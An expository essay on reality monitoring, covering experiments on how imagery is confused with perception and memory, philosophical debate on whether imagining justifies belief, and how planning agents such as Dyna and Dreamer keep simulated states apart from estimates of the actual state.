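A person who mistakes something she imagined for something she saw might still suspect that she is wrong. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) tested this in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. Participants tried to detect stripes in noise while imagining the same stripes, stripes at right angles to them, or nothing. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain".

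The study measured people's tendency to answer "yes" with a statistic called the criterion, which is zero for someone with no bias and higher for someone who says "no" more readily. Among the 102 people in the first experiment, imagining the same stripes lowered the average criterion from 0.22 to 0.01. Among the 111 in the second, it fell from 0.35 to 0.23. People said "yes" more often whether or not the stripes were there, and they became no better at telling stripes from noise. This is what would happen if their imagery added the same amount to the signal in both cases. Imagining different stripes did not make people say "yes" more often, but it made them less accurate.

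The participants were no less sure of their "yes" answers while imagining the same stripes, though they should have been if they knew their imagery was making them say "yes". In the first experiment, their confidence did not change reliably. In the second, they became slightly more confident that they had seen stripes, from about 51 to 54 on the slider. In a statistical model of the ratings, their standards for high confidence shifted along with their standard for saying "yes". Dijkstra and colleagues take this as evidence that imagery changes what people see, not just how they choose to answer, because someone who had only decided to say "yes" more often would have less reason to be sure.

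Yet many participants knew about the effect in general. After the second experiment, they rated from 0 to 100 how imagining the same stripes had influenced their answers. A rating of 50 meant no effect, and higher ratings meant that imagining had made them more likely to report stripes. The average was 68. But higher ratings did not reliably go with larger changes in participants' answers, and the ratings did not predict their confidence during the task. Participants may have worked out what imagining was likely to do without noticing it happen.

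### Effort, control and surprise

People must use more than the strength of an experience to tell whether they are imagining or perceiving something. If strength were the only cue, people with hyperphantasia, who have extremely strong mental images, would constantly mistake those images for real things, but they usually know that they are imagining. People also often recognise that a very faint sight is real.

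The brain could use control as a cue, because people can usually change an image at will but not a sight. Imagining can also take effort, so something a person has worked to picture is unlikely to be in front of them. People use a similar cue in memory, where they are more likely to think they came up with a word themselves if it took some work. But people with post-traumatic stress disorder have images they did not choose and cannot easily stop, and they still generally recognise them as coming from their own minds. The 2023 experiment also counts against any rule that automatically discounts signals a person is producing on purpose, because deliberately imagining stripes made its participants more likely to think that the stripes were real.

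An unexpected signal could be a sign of either the outside world or the imagination, depending on the kind of surprise. People produce their own mental images, so they might be expected to find them more predictable than what they see. But real objects are predictable too, because they obey the laws of physics and do not suddenly appear or vanish. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that someone who suddenly saw a polar bear in her living room would probably doubt that it was real.

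The brain might also use eye movements to tell real things from imagined ones. When a person glances away from a real cup, the light from it falls on a different part of each retina. The shadows of blood vessels inside the eye stay on the same part of the retina, and the brain may ignore them for that reason. This may help people discount flaws in their own eyes, but it is less useful for telling perceived things from imagined ones. People also move their eyes when they imagine a scene, and the brain seems to update the locations of remembered objects as it does those of seen ones. Gershman adds that people who cannot move their eyes can still tell what is real from what they imagine.

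### Theories of the monitor

None of these cues is reliable by itself, so several theories propose a further process that evaluates them. The theories differ on what this process evaluates and what it is for.

In Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, a dedicated mechanism at the front of the brain infers whether sensory activity reflects the outside world, the imagination or noise. This mechanism can go wrong even when the senses are working normally. The theory also links reality monitoring to metacognition, people's ability to evaluate their own thinking, because judging whether a perception is accurate may use the same process as judging whether it is a perception at all. Some evidence connects the front of the brain with such judgements. In 2017, Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett found that people who hallucinated in daily life, with or without a psychiatric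 illness, used the anterior medial prefrontal cortex less during a detection task than people who did not hallucinate.

Fleming's higher-order state space theory gives more weight to the strength of the signal. He proposes that the brain has a detailed model of what might be there, such as a cup or a jug, and above it a much simpler model of whether anything is there at all. The brain judges that something is there mainly by how vivid the detailed representation is. This fits the threshold model closely, since the simpler model distinguishes only between something and nothing.

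The theories make different predictions about a woman who could picture a cup as vividly as she sees one. On Fleming's theory, the image should usually seem real, because vividness is the main evidence. On Lau's theory, the monitor could use another sign of the image's origin to class it as imagined. Hyperphantasia seems to favour Lau's theory, but people who describe their images as being as vivid as sight may not mean that the two would be equally strong in a detection task. A fairer test would match the strength of an imagined and a seen object for the same person, then measure whether she could still tell them apart.

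Gershman's theory of why a brain would have such a monitor borrows from generative adversarial networks, a method of training computer programs to produce realistic images. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Both improve because they are trained against each other. Gershman proposes that the brain's visual system works as a generator and a region near the front of the brain as a discriminator, so that detecting what is imagined is part of how the brain learns to predict the world.

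If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated images, its best method is to compare how often a given pattern appears in each kind. Suppose a pattern of visual activity occurs three times as often when people see things as when they imagine them. The discriminator should then assign a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, that a new instance of the pattern comes from seeing something real.

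Oddly, the theory implies that if the generator were perfect, the discriminator would do no better than chance. A person whose imagination had learned everything it could from experience would be unable to tell what was real from the images alone. Gershman can answer that brains never reach this point, and that the discriminator can also use information about the effort and thought that went into an image. But his account of why the monitor exists still implies that telling imagined from perceived things becomes harder as imagination improves. He calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative", and the evidence he cites for a monitoring region would fit Lau's theory equally well.

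### Seeming real and being believed

In a lucid dream, a person realises that she is dreaming while the dream continues. She may see a staircase that seems as solid as any she has climbed, but she believes that it does not exist. In an ordinary dream, she would have believed that it was real. So an experience can seem real without the person believing that it is.

The 2022 review lists cases of every combination:

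| | Believed to come from outside | Believed to come from the person's own mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seems to come from outside | Ordinary seeing, most dreams, hallucinations that deceive | Lucid dreams, hallucinations that do not deceive |
| Seems to come from within | Some dissociative disorders | Mental imagery, memories |

Gershman concludes that how real something looks does not depend only on how strongly a person believes in it. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost some of their sight, see things that are not there but generally know they are hallucinating. In Gershman's example of the opposite case, someone standing in a papered bathroom is sure that the wallpaper continues behind her head but does not seem to see it there.

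Researchers do not yet know how the brain produces these combinations. The strength of sensory signals might determine how real an experience seems, while a monitoring system in the front of the brain determines what the person believes about it. Or the front of the brain might determine both, with a quick automatic judgement for the experience and a slower one for the belief. Early studies suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex is more involved in lucid dreams than in other dreams, even though both seem real. That fits the first proposal, but there are very few such studies.

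Most of the experiments on stripes did not separate how things looked to people from what they believed. Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge that people asked "was there a grating on the screen?" (a grating is a pattern of stripes) could have been reporting either one. A study by Andra Mihali and colleagues asked about both. Participants learned how a visual illusion worked, then reported what they saw in some trials and what they believed was on the screen in others. What they reported seeing still followed the illusion, but they took it into account when reporting their beliefs.

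The 2023 experiments give further evidence that participants' answers did not simply describe what they had experienced. After the tenth trial, participants practised telling real stripes apart and learned how faint they could be. Dijkstra and Fleming then asked them about the tenth trial again. In the experiment where that trial had shown only noise, 204 of the 339 people changed their answer, and 89% of the changes were from "imagined" to "real". So about 180 people now said, wrongly, that the screen had shown stripes. They had presumably concluded that they could easily have missed something. Since the trial was already over, their new answers reflect what they had come to believe about the experiment more than what they had seen.

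Even a perfect test of whether something looks real would not identify beliefs. A woman might picture her cup broken because she has heard a crash or because she is daydreaming. In both cases, she can tell that she is picturing the broken cup and not seeing it. This ability, called reality monitoring, therefore cannot explain why she believes the cup is broken when she has heard a crash but not when she is daydreaming.

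A sensory threshold also could not keep a reader from believing that elves live forever, since that thought may have no sensory strength to compare with the threshold. To study belief, an experimenter would have to find out what people later relied on. She could offer them a bet on whether the stripes were there, or give them another task in which they would lose something by being wrong.

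## How imagining leads to belief, rightly and by mistake

A woman in a furniture shop wonders whether a couch would fit through her front door. She pictures it standing on end in the doorway, sees its back hit the frame, and comes to believe that it won't fit. That evening she pictures herself putting her cup away on its shelf, but the phone rings before she does it. A week later she believes she put the cup there. Imagining led to a belief both times. She came to believe what she had imagined about the cup, but she never believed that the couch was in her doorway.

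### When picturing is a good reason to believe

Wittgenstein thought that people can't learn about the external world from mental images because images are subject to the will. Langland-Hassan answers that a woman imagining a couch going through a doorway chooses how her image starts but not how it continues. This explains how the image can surprise her, but it doesn't show that she should believe it, because her model of couches and doorways may be inaccurate.

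Kind (2016) argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* that people can learn from what they imagine if they constrain it by facts about the world. Her reality constraint is to picture things as they are, and her change constraint is to let any change have only the consequences it would really have. Someone imagining moving a couch through a doorway breaks the first if they picture an 85 cm deep couch as 75 cm deep, and the second if they let its arms pass through the door frame. Kind treats both constraints as ideals, since nobody pictures a couch perfectly.

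Myers, in *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*, thinks that an imagining must rest on good evidence to justify a belief, and that accuracy is not enough. Suppose the woman has no idea how deep the couch is, guesses 85 cm and happens to be right. Her image is accurate, but it doesn't justify her belief, any more than a sum would if she had guessed the numbers in it. Myers also replies to Wittgenstein that people choose what to reason about and how, yet nobody infers that reasoning can't justify beliefs.

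People are good at imagining some things and bad at others. Myers reports that people often picture a ball continuing to curve after it leaves a curved tube, when it would really go straight. Hungry people tend to assume they will be hungry in an imagined future too. But people make fewer such mistakes about familiar situations and can improve with practice.

Kind, in *How Imagination Gives Rise to Knowledge*, argues that imagining can justify beliefs as well as suggest ideas. The paper's examples are the inventor Nikola Tesla and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, both known for extraordinary visual imagination. Kinberg and Levy (2023), in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, doubt that we can learn much about ordinary people from such cases. They are right that Tesla's success gives the woman no reason to trust her own image. She would have a better reason if she had often pictured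 furniture in doorways and then seen whether it fitted.

### Whether a model can teach its owner anything

Even if the woman's image is reliable, she seems to have put all the information into it herself. Jonathan Egeland argues that someone who pictures a table going through a doorway already has justification for believing it will fit, because she knows the sizes of the table and the doorway. The imagining only helps her use that justification. Kinberg and Levy similarly say that if constraints make imagining reliable, the resulting knowledge does not come distinctively from the imagination.

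In *Learning through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo discuss a puzzle that makes this harder to accept. Two equally tall glasses, one wide and one thin, are filled with water to the same level. If someone tips them at the same rate, which spills first? The wide one does, but people often get this wrong when they simply answer. They often get it right if they close their eyes, imagine holding the glasses and turn their hands until the water would spill.

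Geometry gives the same answer. A half-full glass starts to spill when the water's surface runs from the rim to the opposite bottom corner. This happens at 45 degrees if the glass is as wide as it is tall, and at about 63 degrees if it is half as wide. Someone who works this out knows which facts led to her answer and why they support it, while someone who turns her hands may know neither. She can't say which features of the glasses mattered, or even whether the answer came from her sense of movement or from a visual image. Aronowitz and Lombrozo therefore deny that she has made an inference in the ordinary sense.

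Aronowitz and Lombrozo think she did more than make explicit an answer she already knew implicitly. Her motor system may have contained information about how liquids behave, but no statement about these two glasses. That information could guide her hand when she poured a drink, but she couldn't put it into words or reason from it. She can do both with the answer that the simulation produces. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this process representational extraction.

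They concede part of Egeland's point, because they think a single simulation mainly gives a person access to a justification she was already connected to. Repeated simulations can do more. If she imagines the glasses nearly full and then nearly empty, she can learn that the wide one spills first both times. She can also compare her simulations with real events. A golfer, for example, might discover that her real shots keep landing to the right of where she imagined them. She would then have a reason to correct her model that the real shots alone could not have given her.

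Running a model can also show people what their evidence supports. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe physicists whose experimental results seemed to conflict with a theory called the Bose-Hubbard model. A computer simulation then showed that the theory predicted results like these. The physicists already had the theory and the results, but before the simulation they had no good reason to count the results as support for the theory. Egeland could say that the justification existed all along. Even if it did, nobody could use it before the simulation, so finding it reasonably counts as learning.

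### Memories without labels

The woman was right to conclude something about the couch, but her belief about the cup came from a mistake in memory. In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an account of how people tell memories of real events from memories of things they imagined. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, summarise the theory that grew out of it. A memory doesn't carry a label saying where it came from, so people have to work this out from what the memory is like:

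- Perceptual detail: if the woman really put the cup away, she may remember the cold china and the click as it touched the shelf.
- Context: she may also remember what was on the radio, or what she did just before and afterwards.
- Mental effort: if she only imagined it, she may remember deciding to picture the shelf and working out where the cup would go.

Johnson and Raye also allowed that people can use reasoning to work out whether they only imagined something. If the woman knows that her son was using the cup at the time, she can conclude that she only imagined putting it away.

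These cues make some mistakes likely. The woman knows her kitchen so well that she can picture the shelf in detail without trying, and the resulting memory looks much like a memory of the real thing. She has also put the cup away hundreds of times, so the event seems plausible. She would be less likely to make this mistake in a stranger's house.

The theory is a problem for the idea that scope labels keep imagined contents away from beliefs. When the phone rang, the woman may have had no doubt that she was only imagining. If the label "imagined" did not survive in memory, her brain has to separate the content from her beliefs again each time she remembers it, using evidence that may have faded. A defender of scope labels could reply that people store them but sometimes lose them. This would explain the same mistakes, but not why people rely on detail and effort even when they remember an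 event well.

Researchers test this ability by showing people some things, asking them to imagine others, and later asking which were which. Lavallé and colleagues combined nine brain-imaging studies of such tasks, with 172 healthy participants. They found that these judgements were linked to activity in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, a region also linked to hallucinations. This result is only suggestive because it came from a lenient statistical threshold.

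### Imagination inflation

Maryanne Garry and colleagues showed in 1996 that imagining a childhood event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect they called imagination inflation. Participants rated how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight events that they had rated as unlikely. The experimenters then said they had lost the forms and asked everyone to fill them in again. Elizabeth Loftus, one of the experimenters, later reported that 24% of those who had imagined tripping and breaking a window with their hand became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who had not imagined it.

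The 12% matters because very low ratings tend to rise when people repeat a questionnaire, whether or not they have imagined anything. Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued in 2001 that this could explain the whole effect. An experiment therefore has to compare imagined events with similar events that people did not imagine.

Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, tested whether imagining a childhood event makes people more confident that it happened. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the results were in. They analysed data from 279 people in Poland, who rated on an 8-point scale how confident they were that each of 20 events had happened to them before the age of ten. A week later, participants imagined three of six target events, chosen at random, supposedly to practise controlling their dreams. After another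 week they rated all the events again. Confidence rose by an average of 0.74 points for the imagined events and 0.18 for the other three, so imagining added about 0.56 points.

This effect is real but small. Someone whose rating goes from 2 to 3 still thinks the event probably didn't happen. The average shows that imagining raises people's credence, but not that it usually gives them a new belief.

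It also doesn't show that they are wrong, because picturing a broken window could remind someone of a window she really broke. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided this problem in 1998 by using simple actions that participants had or had not performed in the laboratory. The more often participants later imagined an action they had not performed, the more likely they were to say they had performed it.

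The effect has two main explanations. People may mistake a memory of imagining an event for a memory of the event itself, as the woman did with her cup. Or imagining may make the event come to mind more easily, and people take this ease as a sign that it happened. To counter the first mistake, Dudek and Polczyk had some participants imagine the events through their own eyes, because people more often remember their distant past as if watching themselves from outside. To counter the second, they had others first rate how plausible the events were for a typical Pole of their age, which gave these participants another explanation for why the events felt familiar.

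Dudek and Polczyk also undermined half of the participants' trust in their own memories by giving them a hard memory test and telling them they had done badly. Their ratings did not rise more than those of the other participants. Among the others, confidence in the imagined events rose by 1.15 points with neither cue and by 0.40 with both. The cues made no reliable difference to those who had learned to distrust their memories. But the planned test of whether distrust changed the effect of the cues found no reliable result, so this pattern may be due to chance.

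Participants who reported more vivid imagery did not show larger increases. This is slightly surprising if people judge a memory by its perceptual detail, and some earlier research did find a link with imagery.

Imagining can have stronger effects when combined with outside pressure. Dudek and Polczyk describe a study by Ira Hyman and James Billings, who asked students about several real childhood events and one they had invented. They encouraged students who could not remember an event to think about it and try to imagine it. After two interviews, about a quarter of the students had formed a false memory. Imagining was only part of the cause, because the experimenters had also given the students reason to think the event was real by presenting it that way.

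### Words heard and words imagined

Some people with schizophrenia hear voices, and one explanation is that they mistake things they imagine for things they hear. *Is it inside my head?* (Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for imagined and heard words in 23 patients and 24 healthy people. Participants saw 24 words on a screen and either heard each one through headphones or imagined hearing it. They then saw these words mixed with 12 new ones and said whether each had been heard, imagined or neither.

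The patients were less accurate than the others about words they had imagined, but about as accurate about heard and new words. They did not call imagined words "heard" significantly more often than healthy people did, so their extra mistakes may have come mostly from forgetting the imagined words rather than from mistaking imagination for reality.

This result does not refute the explanation of hallucinated voices, because the sample was too small to rule out a real difference, seven patients had no hallucinations, and the patients' symptoms were milder than those in some earlier studies that did find the confusion. In another task, the patients were worse at judging whether a sound came from inside or outside their heads. But Fivel and colleagues found no correlation between these judgements and the patients' memory for imagined and heard words, so the two kinds of mistake may have different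 causes.

### Whether understanding begins with believing

On Johnson and Raye's account, an imagining turns into a belief when something goes wrong. By contrast, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that people accept a statement as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. He attributed this view to Spinoza and contrasted it with one he attributed to Descartes, on which people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it.

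If so, interrupting people should make them believe false statements but not disbelieve true ones. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues taught people supposed facts about the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star". The word "true" or "false" followed each statement, and sometimes participants also had to respond to a tone. The interruption made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true statements as false. In a later study, people read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Distracted readers recommended longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse, while undistracted readers mostly ignored them.

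Later experiments suggest that this depends on the statement. Uri Hasson and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that people learn almost nothing from being told that a monishna is not a star. When they used statements that would be informative if false, interruption no longer made people believe them. In 2009, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that distracted people could still reject false claims if they had enough background knowledge. Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment in 2022 with plausible and implausible statements. The bias towards "true" did not hold for the implausible ones, which people seemed to treat as false from the start.

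The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Gilbert's theory. People who are busy or know little about a subject tend to accept what they are told, but they don't have to accept a statement to understand it.

The stronger theory would have odd consequences for imagining. Rivadulla Duró (2022), in *On the leaks and boundaries of imagination*, quotes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who applies it to thoughts from imagination as well as perception. A child at a pretend tea party would then believe for a moment that the empty cup was full. Quarantine would remove false beliefs after they had formed instead of preventing them, and people who were tired or distracted while daydreaming would be especially likely to go on believing what they imagined. McGinn, in *On Imagination, Belief, and Action*, holds that the order is reversed, because people must imagine a possibility before they can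 believe it.

The experiments on implausible statements make it doubtful that the child ever believes the cup is full, since she can see that it is empty. But people in those experiments read statements rather than picturing scenes. In a direct test, researchers would interrupt people while they imagined plausible and implausible events, and later find out which ones they relied on.

### Effects without belief

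Imagining can also affect people without changing what they believe. Rivadulla Duró describes a 2010 experiment by Carey Morewedge and colleagues in which some people imagined putting 30 coins into a laundry machine and eating three M&M's, while others imagined three coins and 30 M&M's. When the experimenters offered everyone a bowl of real M&M's, the second group ate fewer. They presumably did not believe they had eaten 30 sweets, but imagining it had reduced their appetite, as eating them would have.

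Rivadulla Duró explains such effects by proposing that some brain systems, including those for emotions and learned associations, respond to mental images as they do to perceptions. These systems do not receive information about where an image came from, even when the person knows she is imagining. This fits the treatment of phobias. Someone terrified of dogs may have often heard and accepted that most dogs are harmless without becoming less afraid, but repeatedly picturing herself with a dog can help.

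If these findings count as failures of quarantine, they differ from the woman's mistake about her cup. The people who imagined eating 30 M&M's would not have concluded that the packet held 30 fewer, but the woman treats what she imagined as a fact when she goes to the shelf for her cup.

### Origin and use

The woman's belief about the cup began as a simulated state and may have kept the same content and much of the same imagery. She was not committed to having put the cup away while she was picturing it, but a week later she was. So we can't tell whether a representation is now a belief just from knowing that it began in imagination.

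The opposite change also happens. Dudek and Polczyk mention non-believed memories, in which people vividly remember an event but no longer believe it happened. Suppose the woman really had put the cup away, but her son convinced her she must have dreamed it. Her memory would come from perception, but she would no longer rely on it.

The woman came to believe what she had imagined because she was mistaken about where the memory came from. Someone who thinks that origin distinguishes belief from imagining could count that mistake as the belief's more recent origin. But people can also have good reasons for coming to believe what they have imagined, as when a detective pictures the butler taking the keys and later finds his fingerprints on the hook. The two beliefs have very different recent causes, but both the woman and the detective now rely on what they imagined when thinking about what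 really happened.

Where a belief came from still matters when deciding whether to trust it. The woman used what she knew about the couch's size to work out that it would not fit, so the shop should listen to her. Her son should look for the cup somewhere other than the shelf.

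## Planning agents: keeping simulated states apart from the estimate of the actual state

An artificial agent that plans by simulation could make a mistake like the woman's about her cup. A kitchen robot might simulate moving a cup to a shelf, lose power, and treat the cup as already moved when it restarts. Engineers can say exactly what prevents this because they write the programs for such agents.

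### What engineers call a belief state

A robot's sensors never capture the whole situation. Its camera misses whatever is behind the sofa, and a single picture doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (Hamrick, 2019) describes the functions an agent can use to cope with this. A recognition function infers the state of the world from sensor data, which Hamrick compares to perceiving. A transition function, or forward model, predicts what an action will do.

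Since the robot can't be certain of the state, it can keep a probability for each possibility. Engineers call the result a belief state. It is a probability distribution over states of the world, given all the agent's past observations and actions. When the robot performs an action a and then observes o, it updates its belief state b by predicting and then correcting, as a Kalman filter does:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σ [P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] ÷ N

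The sum runs over every state s the world might have been in before the action, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the cup being on the table and 0.1 to its being on the floor. Then it bumps the table, which knocks a cup off 20% of the time. The prediction step gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the table and 0.28 for the floor. Next, the camera detects no cup on the table. This happens 10% of the time when the cup is on the table and 80% of the time when it is on the floor. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by these rates gives 0.072 for the table and 0.224 for the floor, which add up to 0.296. The probability that the cup is on the floor therefore rises to 0.224 ÷ 0.296, or about 76%.

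These probabilities work much like a person's credences. Evidence changes them, they can be more or less accurate, and the robot acts on them when it looks for the cup on the floor. But they cover only the states that the designers provided for, so a robot that tracks cups assigns no probability to the claim that elves live forever. The belief state also doesn't include the fact that a bump knocks cups off 20% of the time. That fact is part of the transition function, although a person who knew it would count it among her beliefs. Some philosophers also think that believing something outright requires treating the question as settled, and nothing in the distribution marks a question that way.

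A robot's belief state may also be usable for only some purposes, whereas a person's beliefs are available for any purpose. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in its section *Acting with Reasoning*, points out that an agent usually can't find the best model of the world first and then use it to choose the best action, because which model is best depends on what the agent will do. A rough map of the kitchen may be fine for steering between chairs but useless for picking up a cup.

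The same textbook also uses "belief state" more broadly, for whatever an agent remembers. A stored simulation would be part of the belief state in that sense, so an agent isn't necessarily committed to everything in its belief state. Assigning a probability to something doesn't guarantee commitment either. Before bumping the table, the robot could have calculated that the cup would have a 0.72 probability of still being on the table after a bump. That is the same number as for an actual bump, but the robot's estimate that the cup was on the table at that moment would have stayed at 0.9.

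### Planning now and planning beforehand

Agents that learn a world model can use its rollouts in two ways. One is decision-time planning, in which an agent runs rollouts from its current state and picks the action that leads to the best result. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, describes this as simulating several steps before committing to an action. Go programs do something similar, using the rules of the game as their model. They search a tree of positions, with the actual board at the root and simulated boards on the branches. A simulated board has the same format as the actual one, so the program can tell them apart only by their places in the tree.

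In background planning, the agent uses its model in advance to train the policy that chooses its actions. The classic example is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced around 1990. After each real action, a Dyna agent learns from the result and uses it to improve its model. Between real actions, it takes simulated steps with the model and learns from them by the same rule.

Suppose a Dyna agent values turning left at 0, and each experience, real or simulated, moves this value halfway towards the reward. A real left turn brings a reward of 10, so the value rises to 5. Then the agent simulates another left turn, its model predicts a reward of 10, and the value rises to 7.5. The 7.5 alone doesn't show that the last 2.5 came from a turn the agent never made. Hamrick suggests that systems like this could help explain mental practice, in which people imagine a complex movement,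 such as throwing a ball, and later perform it better.

### How Dreamer works

Dreamer is a more recent series of background planners. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks using the same settings. They believe it was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a sequence of easier tasks. It is still a standard point of comparison, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying drones, presents it as representative of the approach.

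DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor that chooses actions. It represents a situation in two parts. One part, h, carries information forward from the past, and the other, z, describes the present moment. When the agent plays a game, each step goes like this:

1. A sequence model calculates h from the previous h, the previous z and the last action.
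2. An encoder combines h with the new image from the game to produce z.
3. The actor receives h and z and chooses an action.
4. The program carries out the action in the game and stores what happens.

In a rollout, the sequence model calculates h in the same way, but there is no new image, so a different network, the dynamics predictor, produces z from h alone. The actor chooses an action, which the program passes back to the sequence model without carrying it out in the game. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes the dynamics predictor's distribution for z as a Bayesian prior and the encoder's as the posterior.

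| | Playing the game | Running a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The present situation | A stored situation from past play |
| Source of z | Encoder, using h and a new image | Dynamics predictor, using h only |
| Where the action goes | To the game and the sequence model | To the sequence model only |
| Source of the reward | The game | The world model's prediction |
| Immediate use | Choosing the next real action | Training the actor and critic |

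Nothing in the actor's input marks a state as observed or predicted. Training also makes the two kinds of state more alike, because the dynamics predictor learns to match the encoder's output and the encoder learns, more weakly, to produce output that is easy to predict. If the camera failed during play, an engineer could use the dynamics predictor in place of the encoder. The agent would then do the same calculation as in a rollout, but the result would be its estimate of where it was, like the estimate the woman makes as she walks through her dark kitchen.

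DreamerV3 runs rollouts during training, not when choosing its next action. Each rollout lasts 16 steps, and the agent then discards the simulated states. They never become its estimate of the present, but they can still have a lasting effect on its behavior. Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 5 from some situation, and a rollout that begins with digging has a predicted total of 8. Training makes the actor more likely to dig in similar situations, and that change remains after the rollout is discarded.

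### Learning from what never happened

Dreamer's simulations are quarantined, but they still affect its real behaviour. Similarly, picturing the couch changed what the woman in the furniture shop did, although she never believed that it was in her doorway. Dreamer's training depends on what would happen if the agent dug, without treating the digging as something that has happened. If the world model wrongly predicts diamonds where there is lava, the actor will learn to dig into lava, even if the agent is right throughout about where it is.

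The comparison is imperfect because the woman has a belief she can state and use for other purposes, such as telling a friend with the same door not to buy the couch. The actor has only a stronger tendency to dig. It doesn't separately store the claim that digging would lead to diamonds, though the world model can generate that prediction again.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) relies on simulation even more heavily. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned from a fixed set of recordings to collect diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings, then improved its policy on rollouts generated by that model. The world model was normally frozen during this last stage, so the rollouts could change the agent's actions but not its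 predictions. Training the world model on its own rollouts as though they were recordings would have used its guesses as evidence that they were right.

Dreamer 4 also keeps its goals from influencing its predictions. The policy has access to the current task, such as finding a diamond, but the world model does not. In recorded games, people looking for diamonds presumably find more of them than people building houses, so a world model with access to the task might predict a diamond just because the agent was looking for one. This would resemble wishful thinking. The design prevents it by letting the agent's actions, but not its task, affect the predictions, although actions can be misleading in the same way.

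### The two doors

One way to build an agent is to train a model on recordings of an expert, have it predict what the expert would do next, and carry out its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can go wrong even when the model predicts the expert perfectly. The following example is a variation on the paper's, in which the expert was always right.

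There is a prize behind one of two doors, and each door is equally likely to have it. An expert with inside information picks the right door 90% of the time. Someone who sees the expert pick the left door should become more confident that the prize is there:

P(prize left | expert picks left) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the agent has to choose without the inside information. Its model gives each door a probability of 0.5, and the agent picks left at random. If the model treats this choice like the expert's, its probability for the left door rises to 0.9. But the choice was random, so the prize is still equally likely to be behind either door. If the model treats the choice as the agent's own act, it leaves out how likely the expert would have been to choose left, and the probability stays at 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. They conclude that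 an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

When the agent opens the door, it finds out where the prize is, but the mistake can last much longer when results are less clear. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they modelled pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run of 20 rounds, an agent that treated its own choices as evidence pulled arm 3 on 19 rounds, even though arm 1 was the best, and won only five times.

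The agent came to favour arm 3 more even when it lost, because it treated its own choice as evidence that arm 3 was best, and that evidence outweighed the loss. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if arm 3 is best as if arm 1 is, while a loss on arm 3 is a third as likely. So each time the agent pulled arm 3 and lost, its odds in favour of arm 3 over arm 1 doubled (6 × ⅓ = 2). An agent that treated the choice as its own act would have counted only the loss and cut the odds to a third. Ortega and colleagues show three runs for each method. Agents that treated their choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of their runs, while agents that treated them as their own acts ended up mostly pulling arm 1 in all three. Three runs are too few to show how often the problem occurs.

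The agent in these examples is mistaken about who made the choice. It hasn't confused a simulation with reality. It really did pick the left door, so labelling the choice "this happened" would be accurate but wouldn't help. Ortega and colleagues compare the solution to the brain's use of the efference copy to recognise the effects of its own movements.

People are sometimes right to treat their own actions as evidence. Someone who tilts two imaginary glasses to find out which would spill first can learn about the water from the angle of her hands. Ortega and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, since it applies when the choice doesn't depend on the hidden fact, as when an agent picks a door at random and her choice carries no information about the prize.

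### What further training can repair

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next word from text that includes its guess. People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model may continue as though Maxwell were the author.

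Ortega and colleagues propose preventing such mistakes with "counterfactual teaching". The agent makes its own choice, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what he would have done. Training moves the agent's predictions towards the expert's choice, but the task continues from what the agent actually did. The expert must be available throughout training, because recordings don't show what would have happened if he had chosen differently. Ortega and colleagues regard learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem.

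Douglas and colleagues argue that an agent does not need the expert if its designers retrain it on its own actions and their results. In the two-door example, the agent would find the prize in half of its recorded attempts at the left door, so after enough of this training its model would predict a 50% chance of success. The agent would still not know where the prize was, but its model would no longer predict that the door it chose probably had the prize behind it.

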